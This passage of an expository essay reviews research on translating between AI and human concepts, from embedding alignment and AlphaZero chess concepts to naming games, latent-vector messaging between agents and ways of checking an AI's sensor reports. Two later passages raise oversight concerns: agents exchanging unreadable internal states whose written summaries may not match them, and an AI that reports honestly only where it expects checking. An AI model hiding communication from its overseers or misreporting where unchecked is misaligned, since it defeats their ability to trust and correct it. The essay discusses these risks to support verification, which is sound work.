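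Matching a model of pictures with a model of text is harder still. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, found that vec2vec was generally close to guessing. They improved on Dar's method by searching more thoroughly for the best match between clusters. Their score is the share of candidates that land closer than the correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect translation. Their method averaged 0.154, compared with 0.223 for Dar's. With 1,000 captions, about 154 would typically land closer to a picture than the picture's own caption does. With CLIP, which trained on 400 million captioned pictures, fewer than one would.

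This fits the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues found between image and text models. Even a coarse translation can be useful. It let Schnaus and colleagues sort photographs into ten classes with an average accuracy of 47%, although no picture had a label or a caption. It also worked, somewhat less well, when the pictures and captions came from different collections. Once the coarse match is in place, a few known pairs help a lot. With up to 20 pairs, the error was at least 14 times lower than that of the best competing method.

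Schnaus and colleagues also tried data that no human sense provides. For blood cells, one laboratory technique measures which genes are active, and another measures which stretches of DNA are open for use. The method matched the two kinds of measurement with a score of 0.089, better than its average for pictures and captions. Across seven scientific fields, the initial similarity between the two arrangements accounted for 69% of the variation in how well the method worked. These results are some of the best evidence that agents with unfamiliar sensors could be connected, although scientists chose what to measure and which samples to include.

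The researchers could tell that these matches were good only because they also had the correct pairs to check against. They acknowledge that unpaired data can't yet reliably show whether two arrangements are similar enough to match, so a wrong match might go unnoticed. If P, Q and R were about wine, law and chess, but happened to have the same similarities to one another as cooking, medicine and sport, the method would still identify them as cooking, medicine and sport. It would be matching structure without subject matter, as with the agents that move through pitch and through space.

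This kind of translation connects two systems that organise information differently. It can't supply information that one of them never had, and it helps people only if they can already understand one of the two.

### Teaching grandmasters a machine's concepts

People can also try to learn the machine's concepts directly. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched its internal activity for patterns that could explain its choice of moves. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it seemed to be missing from human games. They turned each remaining concept into a set of chess positions with AlphaZero's solutions. Four top grandmasters studied these, and all four got better at solving positions that illustrate the concepts.

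The grandmasters learned from examples, so nobody had to put the concepts into words. That is encouraging, because an unfamiliar concept may have no good definition in human terms. But only four players took part, and people often improve at a type of puzzle just by practising it. A stronger test would compare these players with grandmasters who had studied equally difficult positions unrelated to the concept. The researchers also discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn, so we can't infer from the result what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could master.

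Chess is also an unusually favourable case. The players and the program see the same board, so they don't differ in access, and both play to win, so they hardly differ in priority. Chess is therefore a fairly clean test of whether people can adopt another way of organising the same information, and one of the few tests on a system that learned without human examples. A system with sonar would be harder to learn from, because anyone teaching its concepts to people would first have to turn the echoes into something people can see or hear. That conversion might remove the pattern they wanted to teach.

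### New words for machine concepts

A concept that people have learned to recognise may still need a name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest inventing new words that people and language models can both use. To teach a model a new word, engineers add it to the model's vocabulary and collect examples in which the request contains the word and the answer has the desired property. They then adjust only the vector for that word. Hewitt and colleagues made one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes them more varied.

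Both words express concepts people already had, so the experiment shows people teaching a concept to a machine. It doesn't test the more interesting half of the proposal, which is naming a concept the machine developed by itself. The robot that puts hot rooms and difficult calculations in one category would be a good candidate for testing this. Its owner could name the category "straining" and ask whether the robot is straining before giving it another task.

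A word can have the intended effect on a model even if people don't understand what it means. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), the researchers asked models to explain their new words, then tested each explanation by substituting it for the word in the request. Some explanations contained ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept but had much the same effect on the model. An engineer who judged such an explanation by its effect alone would conclude that it was right, even though it would mislead anyone who read it.

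New words help when people and machines organise the world differently. These experiments used language models trained on human text, which already share most of our vocabulary. A new word for something only the machine can sense would let people talk about it, but they would still have to ask the machine when the word applies.

### Finding where the categories differ

People need to know where an AI's categories differ from theirs before they invent words or retrain anything. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) look for these differences in a model's mistakes, assuming that a model tends to confuse things it represents as similar. They start with a diagram that groups specific human concepts under more general ones, such as "poppy" and "rose" under "flower". For each picture, they enter the probability the model gives to every possible answer, then add up the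 probabilities under each more general concept.

Suppose two models look at a picture of a red poppy and give these answers:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Poppy | 40% | 40% |
| Rose | 35% | 5% |
| Tulip | 20% | 0% |
| Lobster | 5% | 35% |
| Sweet pepper | 0% | 20% |
| Any flower | 95% | 45% |

An ordinary accuracy test would score the models the same, since both put "poppy" first with the same confidence. But A assigns nearly all its probability to flowers, while B seems to group red things together. Both start with 1.74 bits of uncertainty. Moving up one level reduces this to 0.29 bits for A but only to 1.51 for B. Boggust and colleagues define measures of this reduction, of how often a model confuses two particular concepts, and of which parts of the diagram its outputs favor.

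When they applied this to an image classifier, they found that most of its mistakes did not fit the human categories. It often grouped pictures by visual features such as colour, whereas the diagram groups things by biology or use. In another case study, four medical experts found that the diagnosis codes in a set of hospital records did not always follow the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Some of the discrepancies pointed to known faults in the classification itself, a few of which the organisation has since corrected, so a mismatch does not always mean that the machine is wrong.

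This method detects differences in organisation but doesn't remove them. It also uses a model's answers to represent its internal states, and the answers are all human categories. The diagram can show that Model B groups poppies with lobsters, but if Model B also had a category that cut across every answer on the list, the diagram would show only scattered errors. Methods that read the internal states directly have a similar limitation when they describe a state by the words it makes more likely, because they would miss a state that matters to the system but doesn't affect its choice of words.

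The image classifier in this study learned from labelled photographs. The method could reveal that a sonar robot like the Robat confuses fences with plants, but people would still have to work out why.

### Agreeing on names through shared tasks

The methods described so far start from one side's categories. In a *naming game*, the agents start with no vocabulary and build one by trying to refer to things. Two agents face the same few objects. One chooses an object and says a word for it, inventing one if necessary. The other points to the object it thinks the word refers to, and the first indicates whether this is right. If the guess is right, both agents rely more on the word and adjust its meaning to fit the object. If it is wrong, the second agent learns which object the first one meant. The agents then change partners and play again, often many thousands of times.

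In *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions in Populations of Autonomous Agents Grounded in Continuous Worlds* (2024), Botoko Ekila, Van Eecke, Beuls and colleagues ran such games with simulated agents. Each agent stores the meaning of a word in terms of its own measurements, so two agents can store different meanings for the same word. The populations still developed a shared vocabulary that worked, even when some agents had faulty or differently calibrated sensors, or when agents in the same population had different sensors.

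The method is therefore unusual because it addresses differences in what systems can sense as well as in how they organise it. For example, a robot with a camera and a robot with sonar might both have to fetch crates in a warehouse. The camera robot might use the word "bolu" for orange crates, while the sonar robot learns that "bolu" crates return a sharp echo, because every orange crate in the warehouse is metal. Each can then ask the other for a "bolu" and get the right crate, even though neither can sense what the other senses.

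The word "bolu" works only as long as colour and material go together. If someone brings in an orange crate made of cardboard, the robots will disagree, and they will need more games to decide whether "bolu" means the colour, the material or both. They could not have predicted this disagreement from their earlier successes. To play the game, each robot must also be able to point to an object and recognise what the other is pointing to. Quine's worry about pointing applies here too, but two robots that only have to fetch the same crate don't need to resolve it.

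The tasks also affect which words appear. Robots that never need to distinguish a full crate from an empty one have no reason to invent separate words for the two. People who wanted to share a vocabulary with a machine would have to give it tasks that depend on the distinctions they care about. This is one of the few ways to stop different priorities from leaving gaps in the vocabulary, though it doesn't give the machine human goals.

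### Agents that pass on internal states

Some researchers look for words that people and machines can share, while others want machines to communicate with one another without words. A language model computes with vectors and turns them into words only at the end. In *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) review a fast-growing body of work that treats these vectors as the natural medium for machine reasoning, memory and communication. They say this avoids the redundancy of language and the loss of detail when a model has to choose one word at a time. But they say people can't read the vectors directly, because the individual numbers don't correspond to anything we would recognise.

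In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) built two agents that work this way. The first agent plans a task and sends the internal state, a vector, from which it produced each word of the plan, instead of the text. The second agent adapts these vectors with a small additional network and learns to act on them. Training rewards the second agent for behaving differently when the vectors come from the wrong task, because it might otherwise ignore them. The table shows how often it completed simulated household tasks.

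| What the second agent receives | Familiar kinds of task | Unfamiliar kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| The plan in words | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Internal states from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |

Sharing internal states has a modest advantage over using words. An agent trained on complete written plans reached 67.1% and 64.9%, which is closer to the score for internal states. On a set of mathematics problems, written plans did slightly better overall, 38.4% against 36.9%, though internal states did better on the hardest problems. Speed may be the bigger advantage. Du and colleagues trained a third network to compress a message to as few as eight vectors, which made communication up to 24 times faster while the agents performed about as well.

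The sender and receiver can be different models. When Du and colleagues trained a receiver based on Meta's LLaMA to use states from Alibaba's Qwen, it succeeded in about 71% of both kinds of task. So engineers can fairly easily bridge a difference in organisation between two models if they can train the receiver on many examples. However, both models had learned from human text, and neither had a sense the other lacked.

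This trend makes the problem harder for people. When agents talk in English, they have to fit what they say at least roughly into human categories, and their owners can read the messages. If they exchange internal states instead, they can develop and share distinctions that have no word. Their owners could also require a written summary, but nothing guarantees that it would match the states. Even the written plan in this experiment leaves something out, since the states have an advantage over it.

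Owners can learn more by altering the messages. If a translator says a message means "the mug is in the fridge", the owner can replace it with one that supposedly means "the mug is on the shelf" and see whether the second agent goes to the shelf. Du and colleagues did something similar by scrambling the vectors with a random rotation. Success on familiar tasks fell to 57.9%, lower than with no message, so the agent must have been relying on the content.

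### Checking a translation when people can't perceive what it describes

People who learn a foreign language can usually look at what a speaker is talking about. They can't do this when the speaker is an AI describing something it detects with a sense they lack. Suppose an AI listens to factory machinery at frequencies no person can hear and marks some bearings with an internal signal that engineers have named "grey". A translator says "grey" means "will fail within a month".

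The engineers can treat the translation as a prediction. They write down which bearings the AI marked grey, leave all the bearings running and wait. Suppose 16 of the 20 grey bearings fail within the month (80%), compared with 9 of the other 180 (5%). The engineers would then know that the signal carries information about failure, even though they heard nothing themselves.

The engineers still don't know whether the signal means failure. It might mean "the grease is old", if bearings with old grease usually fail. More counting of the same kind won't show which translation is better, because both predict much the same failures. The engineers have to find or create cases where the translations disagree, for example by putting fresh grease in some worn bearings. If the signal disappears but the bearings still fail, "the grease is old" was the better translation. The Wiltschkos did the same with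 their robins when they changed the tilt of the magnetic field separately from its polarity.

A separate instrument gives an answer sooner. The engineers could take out a few grey bearings and examine them under a microscope, or measure their temperature. The instrument is of little use unless it is independent of the AI. If the engineers calibrated it with the AI's reports, the two would agree even where both were wrong. The instrument only has to measure something that would be different if the translation were false, not everything the AI detects. For example, biologists found the ultraviolet patterns on flowers by photographing them, without having to see as a bee does.

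Translating a message into human terms and back is a weaker test, but it needs no new measurements. A translator that loses information will usually fail it. But a translator that swapped "hot" and "cold" in both directions would restore every message perfectly while telling people the opposite of the truth. The round trip therefore can't prove that a translation is correct. Jha and colleagues used it as one condition among several, and tested correctness with passages that both models had processed.

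Another way to test a translation is to have people use it. If a technician who reads only the translated reports replaces the right bearings about as often as the AI would, the translation keeps the information that matters for that job. It may still leave out information that matters for other jobs.

If engineers check 300 randomly chosen cases and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the translation fails in fewer than 1% of such cases. This applies only to cases like the ones they sampled, not to a new kind of bearing or an AI that has changed its categories since the test. It also doesn't cover an AI that reports honestly only where it expects someone to check, a danger created by training a reporter on human judgements. The engineers can reduce this risk by waiting until the AI has reported before choosing which cases to check, and by keeping the choice of instrument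 out of its control.

Some claims can't be checked in any of these ways yet. An AI might say that a bearing will last for 40 years, or that two materials differ in a way that no existing instrument can detect. Until such claims can be checked directly, people can test only what they imply about things that can be measured now, such as the bearing's wear after one year.
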